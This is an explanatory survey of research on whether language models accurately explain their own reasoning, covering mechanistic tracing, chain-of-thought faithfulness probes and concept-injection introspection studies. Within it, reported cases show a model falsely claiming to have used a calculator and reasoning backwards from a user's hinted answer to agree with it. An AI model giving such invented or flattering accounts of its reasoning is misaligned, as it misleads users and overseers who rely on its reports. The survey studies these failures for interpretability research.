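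### Objections to changing the input

Simulatability tests, like hint tests, change the input and see what happens to the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this method works for language models. They argue from earlier studies and report no new experiments. Their paper sets simulatability aside, but their objections apply to any test of this kind.

Their first objection is that a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. This is a serious problem for single cases like the gender swap, but less serious for averages. The predictor faces the same unpredictable answers with and without the explanation, so randomness alone wouldn't make explanations look helpful. Randomness does lower the best possible score. Mayne and colleagues ran two models many times and calculated the gain for an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. That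 gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual gains of about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall must have some other cause.

Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change a model's answer, so researchers might attribute a change to a patient's age when the new wording caused it. Mayne and colleagues partly protect against this by describing every patient with the same template, so that little changes except the relevant facts. Researchers could also measure how often meaningless edits change the answer, and count a detail's effect only if it is clearly larger than the effect of those edits. Few of the tests described so far include that comparison.

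Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a model may ignore its input and answer from general knowledge. Some models go on labelling a review as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses an opinion. The method seems to succeed here, as Herrewijnen and colleagues accept, because an explanation that attributes the label to those words must be wrong. Their stronger objection is that unnatural inputs can make a model behave oddly or refuse to answer. Cases drawn from real data reduce this risk, but a model may recognise them, as Gemini 3 Pro sometimes did with the diabetes questions, which came from a well-known dataset.

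These objections are good reasons to repeat each question, make realistic changes and distrust single examples, but they don't show that altering inputs is useless.

### A correct prediction from a false account

A more basic limit is that an explanation can help people predict what a model will do without describing how the model does it. Suppose a lender decides by postcode but always says that he decided by income, and an observer compares 100 pairs of real applications. In 90 pairs, income and postcode point to the same result, because poorer applicants tend to live in the same areas. In the other 10, they point to different results. An observer who believes the lender will be right about 90 pairs. If she would have been right about 70 without any explanation, it prevents 20 of her 30 errors, a gain of 67%. That is higher than the gain for any of the 18 models, even though the lender's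 explanation is false.

The 10 remaining pairs would expose him only if the observer looked at them separately. Counterfactuals taken from real data preserve such links between features. Invented ones can break those links but may describe people who couldn't exist, so a careful audit of the lender would use both kinds.

A true explanation can also score zero, because the score measures how much the audience learns from it. If the explanation is that the model relied on the patient's age, and the predictor had already assumed so, the explanation doesn't improve the prediction.

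An explanation could predict a model's answers perfectly and still misdescribe its reasoning. Two models might give the same answer in every case anyone tries, one by weighing the evidence and the other by recalling similar patients from its training data. The same explanation would predict both models' answers equally well, but it could correctly describe the reasoning of only one.

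## Comparing a model's account with its internal computation

Researchers have to look at activations to distinguish two models that reach the same answers in different ways. This is easier with a language model than with a brain, because the model's developers can record every activation, change any of them and run the model again. It is still hard to work out what the activations represent.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

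Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, does when asked for the sum of 36 and 59. The researchers broke its activations down into *features*, patterns that become active for a recognisable kind of input, and traced how the features affected one another. They found two paths running in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrived at a sum near 92.
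- The other path found the last digit. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, using something like an entry in a memorised addition table, and arrived at a sum ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answered 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its explanation was that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. This is a valid justification, because anyone who follows those steps will get 95 and can see why it is right. But it is mostly false as an account of what caused the answer. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5, but the researchers found that it used the same two paths in this conversation too, and neither path carries a 1.

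Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without that guidance and so develops its own methods.

A simulatability test would not have exposed the error, because carrying gives the right sum too.

"I added the ones" is a claim about what the model did, though one could object that "how did you get that?" is often a request to show some working, which the model supplied. A more serious objection is that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so it could have missed some carrying. The researchers checked that the features they found affect the model's output. For example, the table entry for 6 and 9 also helps the model predict the year in a certain journal citation. When the researchers replaced it with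 the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Real steps and invented ones

The same project examined reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its features showed that it worked out the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't easily calculate. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no trace of calculation.

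The researchers then gave the model the cosine problem with a hint. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. But its internal computation had produced the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 4 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. Hint tests show that a hint changed the answer, but here the researchers could also see how the model worked backwards from the hint.

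Some of the model's explanations do name a real cause. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, explaining that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't contain that word, but features for preeclampsia were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which would point to a problem with the bile ducts or gallbladder.

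The model may have explained its diagnosis better than its addition because medical texts describe diagnostic reasoning at length, while hardly anyone writes about adding numbers by two parallel estimates. But the researchers picked these few examples to demonstrate a method, so the examples don't show how often a model's explanations are right.

### Notes on a whiteboard

A chain of thought can help a model reach an answer without describing how it got there. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an analogy. Suppose you have to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but you lose your memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board, think and add one word. You would write down whatever you needed next, such as a subtotal, but not how you worked it out. You might also use abbreviations that only you would understand. You couldn't solve the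 problem without the board, but a visitor who read it as a record of your thoughts could easily be misled.

A language model is in a similar position because each step starts from the text alone. Levy and colleagues therefore treat the reasoning text as a *state*, the information a process needs to continue, rather than a log of what the process has already done.

Their main example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones. To get 42, the program computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. It needs the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, but the list doesn't show the multiplications, and few people would call it an explanation of 42.

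Such a list may be incomplete, since a different program might compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second. The numbers also may not mean what they seem to mean. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and still get the right answer.

This argument shows that reasoning text can be useful without being a faithful explanation, but not how often real models write misleading text. Models learn from human writing, which is some reason to expect them to use words in the ordinary way. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which models wrote irrelevant reasoning and still gave accurate answers, so a model can use words in a way that doesn't match their ordinary meaning, but researchers had deliberately trained those models to do this.

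### Has the model already decided?

If a model has settled on an answer before it starts to reason in writing, the written reasoning can't have produced that answer. Researchers look for early answers with a *probe*, a small program trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple probe, based on the model's activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning begins. The researchers average the activations for questions that the model goes on to answer "yes" and subtract the average for those it answers "no". The result is a direction, and they test whether the activations for a new question point along it.

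A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, the probe might pick up on wording in the question that makes one answer likely. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Therefore I am. I Think* by changing the activations. They studied decisions about whether to use a software tool, and in some cases a probe could read the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found reversed the decision in between 7% and 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model's reasoning then often justified the new decision.

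How early a model settles on an answer depends partly on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a second model that read only the reasoning text and identified which answer, if any, the text had reached so far. They tested two large reasoning models on MMLU, which mostly asks for facts, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has harder, multi-step science questions. On the easier questions, the probe could predict the final answer long before it was apparent from the text.

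They summarised this with a score that compares how fast the two methods became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A score near 0 means that the answer became identifiable from the model's internal computation and from its written reasoning at about the same rate.

| Model | Easier questions (MMLU) | Harder questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

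DeepSeek-R1 seems to have worked out the harder answers as it wrote. GPT-OSS did so to a lesser extent, so difficulty isn't the only factor in whether a model reasons this way. On the easier questions, both models often wrote a derivation of an answer they already had. Such a derivation may still be a sound justification, but it isn't how the model found the answer.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method, cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer at once. In most cases a single sentence moved the model from uncertainty to its final answer, and later sentences changed that answer little. Google's Gemma 4 often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b often did so after 43% to 68%.

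They checked this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when they altered 20% of the numbers after the point of commitment, but only 61% of the time when they altered 20% of the numbers before it. The comparison isn't quite even, because in the second case they also removed all the later text, and that text might have helped the model recover. But the early steps clearly matter. The researchers had also left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning, so one would expect reasoning to help with the rest.

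Models often write phrases such as "wait, let me check" after they have committed to an answer. Scalena and colleagues found that these late checks had little or no influence on the answer. Boppana and colleagues consider such phrases more meaningful, because they appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large change of mind. But their tests of whether the phrase and the change came at the same moment gave inconsistent results. So a model that questions itself was probably unsure at some point, but not necessarily when it wrote the phrase.

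Probes cannot detect every decision early. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested probes on a model that could choose not to act, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probes scored at most 0.68, about the same as a prediction from the text alone. At the end they scored 0.976. The paper warns that this last score is poor evidence that the stated reason existed beforehand, because a probe at the end may only be detecting what the model has just written.

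### Injecting a thought

Unlike the person in the whiteboard analogy, who loses all their earlier thinking, a model recomputes the same activations for the earlier text at every step or keeps a stored copy of them. The activations behind an answer therefore still exist when the model explains it. To test whether the model can report anything about them, researchers need to know what they contain, and one way to do this is to insert known content into them.

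Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a technique called *concept injection*:

1. The researcher asks the model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "bread", and records its activations just before it replies.
2. He subtracts the average activations for many other words. What remains is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for bread.
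3. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he may inject a thought into its activations, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. On some trials he adds the bread vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and replies. On others he adds nothing.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have no false alarms in 100 trials only about 5% of the time, so the real rate is probably below 3%.

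A model could also infer the injected concept from its own output, for example by noticing that it keeps talking about bread. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept. In one example, he injected a vector for text in capital letters, and the model immediately reported an unexpected pattern that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

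Other controls tested whether an injection simply makes a model say "yes". Injecting the same vectors didn't increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions where the right answer was "no". The model also detected random vectors much less often than concept vectors. Even when Lindsey made the random vectors much stronger, it detected only 9 out of 100. And when he told the model it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections, so it wasn't claiming to detect a thought just so that it could talk about the injected concept.

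Lindsey set four conditions for a model's report on its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, and not just put an impulse into words. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

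Another of his experiments produced something close to confabulation. The model had to say what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but the researcher replaced its response with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model normally said it was an accident. If the researcher retroactively injected the vector for "bread" before the word appeared, the model often said it had meant the word and made up a reason why it had come to mind, much as Gazzaniga's split-brain patient explained the shovel. Injecting the vector after the word didn't have this effect. So the model seems to have used its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant the word, but it invented the explanation.

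### Noticing a thought or noticing something odd

Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's main experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true on exactly the same trials, so a correct "yes" can't show which of them the model had noticed. They therefore added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open models frequently mistook these for trials with altered activations, even when told to distinguish the two. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on Claude because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

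They also doubt that a perfect score would prove much. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. It would detect injections reliably, but without representing the altered state as its own.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) disagrees. It counts detecting an internal change as introspection if the model's report depends on the change, doesn't go through the model's own output and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. It traces this ability to a small set of components that recurred in three families of models. The disagreement is partly about how strictly to define "introspection". Even under the looser definition, the ability does very little to help a model explain itself, since a person who can say only that something odd just happened in her head can't say why she chose the shovel.

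Singh and colleagues raise a different problem for experiments in which a model sees examples labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. A model can succeed without privileged access to its activations if the labels are related to what the text is about. They were related in these experiments, and simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the text, the models did little better than they would have by always giving the most common label.

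### Models that guess "apple"

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. They distinguished between detecting that a concept had been injected and identifying which concept it was.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate of detection at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
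| Highest rate of correct naming at any layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Neither model claimed to detect anything when there was no injection, though Qwen had only 30 such trials, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

When the models guessed wrong, they named common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to be close to it, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened without reliable access to what it was. The models sometimes name the concept correctly, but this may be because an injected vector for bread makes any model more likely to write "bread".

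They tested this by making the model say the concept word before the question, which raised correct naming more than detection. In Qwen, naming rose by 17.7 percentage points and detection by 11.4, each measured at the layer where it gained most. If both depended on a single ability, we would expect them to rise by similar amounts.

Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a person detects that something has happened but makes up an explanation of what it was. One of their own controls weakens the evidence that the model detects anything. At one setting, Qwen also answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often about injected thoughts, so it probably does detect something, but some of those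 answers must come from a general readiness to agree with this kind of question.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more sensitivity to content. They injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a smaller Qwen model, which normally answered that nothing had been injected. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which concept had been injected, about a third of the 3.17 bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts with certainty. But Lederman and Mahowald object that the design doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to say it.

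### A habit of saying no

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, investigated how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects injections. They found a set of features, which they call gates, that make the model answer "No" by default. An injection activates some of the very many features in earlier layers that can suppress these gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model says that it detects a thought.

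To test this, they reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They then set the gates to the values they would have had during an injection, but injected nothing. The model falsely reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of these trials, so its reports depend on the gates.

Resetting the gates had a smaller effect on naming. When the researchers made the model guess the concept, its success rate fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports the view that detecting and naming a concept are largely separate. The two also relied on different layers.

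The ability came from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The developers of another model, OLMo, publish versions from each stage of training. In OLMo, the ability first appeared after the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Training it only to imitate good answers did not produce the ability.

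Later training also seems to suppress the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the part of Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, its detection rate at a low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues' results don't settle the dispute with Singh and colleagues, because a gate that responds to anything unusual would explain them equally well.

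Some tests of this kind may also be easier than they look. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple probe got 99.1%, and the same kind of probe got 37.2% even on an untrained network with random weights. Altering activations leaves a trace that spreads through the network and is easy to detect. A model that can report such a trace doesn't necessarily have access to the subtler computations behind an ordinary answer. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on the set-up, falling to 37.7% when the researchers altered a slightly later layer.

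### Reports that share parts with decisions

In injection experiments, models report on a state that the researchers created. Atkinson and colleagues instead studied reports about something their models had learned in training, the preferences of invented characters. They found that choosing and reporting overlapped more in the accurate reporters, and they traced the difference to particular layers of the 64-layer models. In the accurate reporters, the newly trained weights mattered most at layer 38 for both choosing and reporting. In the inaccurate ones, they mattered most at layer 38 for reporting but at layer 49 for choosing, which is too late to affect anything computed at layer 38.

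These measures of importance are estimates, so the researchers checked them with an experiment. They ranked the pieces of the newly trained weights by their importance for one task, switched off all but the top few and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer pieces than those that reported inaccurately to recover the same share of the original effect. This supports the idea that the accurate models used one stored preference for both tasks.

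This method could eventually let researchers check a self-report without already knowing the right answer, or even understanding the report. For now, it works only on groups of models in this simple setting. Atkinson and colleagues point out that a model that reports accurately but has little overlap between the two tasks might be a "correct confabulator", meaning that its account of its preferences is true but doesn't come from those preferences.

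### Training a model to describe its own parts

Instead of asking whether models can already describe their computations, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports an attempt to teach them. The researchers used existing tools to find the right answers to three kinds of question about a model, and then trained models on those answers:

- What does this feature respond to? If it is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
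- If we replaced this activation with one from a different input, would the output change, and to what?
- If we removed these words from the prompt, would the answer change, and to what?

The third kind uses the hint test for training, since the words removed may be a hint. In all three, a model generally learned to explain itself better than other models learned to explain it. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access.

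For the first kind of question, they trained several models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of scores below shows how well the descriptions matched reference descriptions, out of 100. The second column is for a harder test on complete activations, which the models hadn't trained on. It shows how well the descriptions predicted when those patterns would be active, with 100 being a perfect correlation.

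| What produced the descriptions | Single features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its assistant version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training example | 58.5 | 38.9 |

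The model described itself much better than Qwen described it and, on complete activations, much better than its more capable 70B relative did. But its predecessor described it just as well. Privileged access here seems to come from using the same internal format as the model being explained, and two closely related models share most of that format. In support of this, the 70B model scored 74.1 when the researchers aligned its activations with those of the smaller model beforehand, and 63.9 when they didn't.

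Strictly speaking, none of the models explained itself. The researchers trained a copy of the target model to describe the unchanged original, so even in the first row, the model giving the descriptions differs slightly from the one being described. Knowing that a feature stands for city names is also much less than knowing why the model gave a particular answer. But a copy describing its original needed only 0.8% of the training data to match the copying method in the last row.

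### Translating activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* announced a method of training Claude to turn its activations into readable text. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The first turns its input into another form, and the second tries to rebuild the input from that form. Here that form is ordinary language, so a description is good if the second network can recover the original activations from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with access to such descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents using other methods.

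The announcement acknowledges that the translations aren't perfect. The translator is a language model, so it can write a fluent sentence that misdescribes an activation. Rebuilding the activations is a useful check, but it doesn't guarantee that the words mean what a human reader takes them to mean, because the two networks could come to share a private code, like the program that adds 10 to every number it writes. A stricter check would be to change the activation and see whether the translation changes to match.

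## Whether better reasoners explain themselves better

To find out whether better reasoners explain themselves better, researchers have to measure both abilities in the same people or models. They also need separate tests for giving good reasons for an answer and accurately reporting what caused it, because someone could get better at the first without getting better at the second.

### Students who explained physics examples

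Some of the best-known evidence about good reasons comes from students learning physics. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1989), in *Self-Explanations*, had students read textbook chapters and then talk aloud as they studied worked examples. One example treats the knot joining three strings as the object on which the forces act, without giving a reason. A student might supply one by noting that all three strings pull on the knot, and that the pulls must balance because the knot isn't moving.

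The students then solved problems on their own. The best four averaged 82% correct and the worst four 46%. The better solvers had explained far more of the examples to themselves, often by working out when a step applies or which principle it follows from. They were also better at noticing when they hadn't understood something.

Psychologists call this habit "self-explanation", but the students were explaining a textbook's solutions, not how they had reached their own answers. The study is therefore evidence about how well people give good reasons, not how well they describe what caused their answers. It was also very small, and it can't show whether explaining made the students better at physics or whether the better students had more to say.

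A later experiment suggests that explaining helps students learn. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi and colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain each sentence of a passage about blood circulation, while 10 others read the passage twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among those who explained and by 22 among those who reread. Part of the link between explaining and ability may therefore come from study habits, and a good explanation may show that a student has studied well, not necessarily that she is bright.

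### More arguments for one's own side

In *Everyday Reasoning and the Roots of Intelligence* (1991), David Perkins, Michael Farady and Barbara Bushey asked people about public questions, such as whether more money for state schools would significantly improve teaching, and counted the arguments each person gave on either side. People with higher IQs gave more arguments for the side they favoured, but no more for the other side. The researchers concluded that people "invest their IQ in buttressing their own case".

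This result directly supports the claim that giving reasons is a sign of intelligence, at least if more reasons are better. But counting arguments doesn't show whether they are sound, and someone who can think of six reasons for a mistaken view may be harder to correct than someone who can think of two. The result fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others.

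In *Associations Between Myside Bias on an Informal Reasoning Task and Amount of Post-Secondary Education* (2003), Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich asked 112 university students for arguments for and against their positions on three issues. The students gave more arguments for their own side on all three, and those with higher cognitive ability were no less one-sided. An interviewer who wants to know how well a candidate thinks might therefore learn more by asking the candidate for the best case against their decision.

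### Ability and knowing one's own biases

Evidence from people gives much less support to the idea that better reasoners report the causes of their judgements more accurately. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, described common errors of judgement to students, such as judging a decision by its outcome. The students rated how prone they and other people were to each error. They generally rated other people as more prone, a tendency psychologists call the *bias blind spot*.

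More able students didn't have a smaller blind spot, and if anything theirs was slightly larger. When the researchers tested the students on the errors themselves, those without a blind spot were no better at avoiding them. This suggests that the more able students weren't simply right to think themselves less biased than others, although able people do avoid some of these errors more often. In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Irene Scopelliti and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure the blind spot and also found that it was distinct from intelligence.

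These studies ask people how biased they are in general, not why they made a particular decision. A student could rate herself as less biased than average and still correctly report why she chose her flat. The study of people choosing homes and films comes closer to testing how well people explain particular decisions, because it compared the weight each person said they gave each attribute with the weight it had in their choices.

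In that study, Morris and colleagues also gave participants tests of reasoning ability and attention and questionnaires about how much they reflect on themselves, among other measures. Participants' accuracy about their own choices varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The researchers first allowed for obvious influences, such as how well people had understood the questions and how easy their method of choosing was to describe, which accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation. None of the other measures, including reasoning ability, significantly predicted accuracy once the researchers corrected for having tested so many. Even without the correction, none showed a strong or consistent relationship.

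People who said they had good insight into themselves weren't more accurate either. So people's confidence in their self-insight is poor evidence that they have it, at least for choices of this kind.

The result rules out a strong link between reasoning ability and self-knowledge more convincingly than a weak one. Each person's accuracy score was a correlation over just nine attributes, so it was imprecise, and imprecise scores make real relationships look weaker. Suppose the true correlation between reasoning ability and self-knowledge were 0.3, and that half of the variation in the accuracy scores and 30% of the variation in the reasoning scores were noise. The researchers would then expect to see a correlation of only about 0.18 (0.3 × √(0.5 × 0.7)). With more than 200 people in each of three studies, they would probably have noticed a correlation of that size, but could easily have missed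 one that was half as large.

### Larger models and their written reasoning

Language models are easier to compare because developers release them in several sizes. A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Within a model family, larger models usually do better on tests, so researchers often use size as a rough measure of ability.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. The researchers cut the chain of thought short after each sentence and made the model answer at once. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owned at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population owned at least four. When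 the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

In that case the model clearly used what it had written, but often it didn't. The table gives results for a 175-billion-parameter model on four of the eight question sets. The last column is 0 if cutting the reasoning short never changes the answer, and is higher the more often it does.

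| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Effect of cutting reasoning short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

Reasoning can change a model's answers without improving them, as it did on the logic questions. On the easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer it would have given without reasoning.

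Lanham and colleagues measured how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of questions, the model with 175 billion parameters changed its answer less often than the one with 13 billion. On addition problems, whose difficulty the researchers could control, larger models also relied less on their reasoning, and every model relied on it less for easier sums. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from reasoning on the eight original sets, perhaps because they couldn't use it.

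Lanham and colleagues describe this as a loss of faithfulness in larger models. But a model that doesn't need its written reasoning may still describe its reasons correctly. Someone who knows by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 can truthfully say she answered from memory, although saying so has no effect on her answer. The researchers accept that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, though they see more ways for it to go wrong. Their comparison of model sizes therefore shows that more capable models depend less on what they write when the questions are easy for them, but not that these models are worse at reporting the causes of their answers.

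Newer models still show some of this pattern. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that models in thinking mode, which makes them reason at length before answering, settled on an answer after 25% to 27% of their reasoning, compared with 39% to 48% with that mode off. But their reasoning was about four times as long in thinking mode, so they wrote two to three times as much before settling. Thinking mode therefore produced more text that could have affected the answer as well as more unnecessary text.

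Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics problems. They stopped each response after every step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached the right answer. A right answer was more likely than not at every point, including before the first step, in 25% of the smallest model's responses and 39% of the largest model's. Thinking mode, which they tested only on the smallest model and on fewer problems, raised that model's share from 24% to 61%.

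Du and colleagues conclude that larger models do better mostly because they have effectively solved more problems before they begin to write. Their experiment shows only that larger models reach the answer more reliably. It doesn't show that they could do so without written reasoning, because a model restarted from the beginning still wrote out its reasoning before answering. A student who always solves quadratic equations correctly on paper would also be likely to succeed at every point, but might be unable to solve them without the paper. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 can still need its written reasoning on hard questions.

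The same study shows why readers struggle to tell which steps matter. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its eventual answer didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Both sentences look like sensible checks. Other models that judged the importance of steps from the text beat a simple baseline, and larger judges did better than smaller ones, but all fell well short of the best achievable score.

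### Models that state the rule they follow

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested whether models that can follow a rule can also state it. They showed a model short lists of words, each labelled true or false according to a simple rule, such as whether the list contains the word "lizard". The model then had to label a new list and, in a separate test, put the rule into words. They included awkward cases, such as "parisian" when the rule required "paris", to check that the model was following the intended rule and not a similar one.

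For each model, the researchers used the three types of rule it had followed best. The results for stating the rule were very different:

| Model | Stated the rule correctly |
|---|---|
| Curie (13 billion parameters) | 1% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 7% |
| GPT-4 (size not public) | 72% |

GPT-4 also picked the right rule from two options every time, while the other models did no better than chance. It still failed to state the rule in 28% of cases, though it followed these rules almost perfectly.

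Even after the researchers trained GPT-3 to follow ten types of rule with more than 90% accuracy, it didn't state a single rule correctly in 200 attempts. They then trained it on correct explanations, and it still scored zero on seven of the ten types. A model can evidently become very good at a task without being able to describe what it is doing, much like the skilled cyclists and joke-tellers who can't give a rule for what they do.

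The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is some of the strongest evidence that more capable systems give better causal accounts, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 observed itself. The labelled lists were in the prompt when the model had to state the rule, so it could have worked out the rule from them, as an outsider would. GPT-4 is better at finding patterns and, unlike GPT-3, had been trained to follow instructions. Sherburn and colleagues doubt that the instruction training explains the whole difference, because the GPT-3 they trained did so badly.

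Intelligence could improve people's explanations of what caused their choices without any introspection. Someone who notices that she has chosen the last of a row of items five times running can infer that position influences her. A psychologist could draw the same inference from the same evidence, and a better reasoner will be better at drawing it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made only one choice, so they had no such pattern to find.

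Model size has had less consistent effects on how well models report preferences that aren't in the prompt. It made little difference in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, but of the Qwen3 models that Atkinson and colleagues trained, only the largest showed signs of learning to report such preferences. Most of the work on stating rules dates from mid-2023. Models have since become much better at puzzles of this kind, so GPT-4's failure rate is a poor guide to how current models would do.

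### Different measures, different trends

In a broader comparison, Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations given by 18 models help others predict the models' answers. The table lists the models in each family from smallest to largest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, so the last three rows follow each company's own ranking.

| Family | Reduction in prediction errors |
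|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 30.8%, 28.4% |

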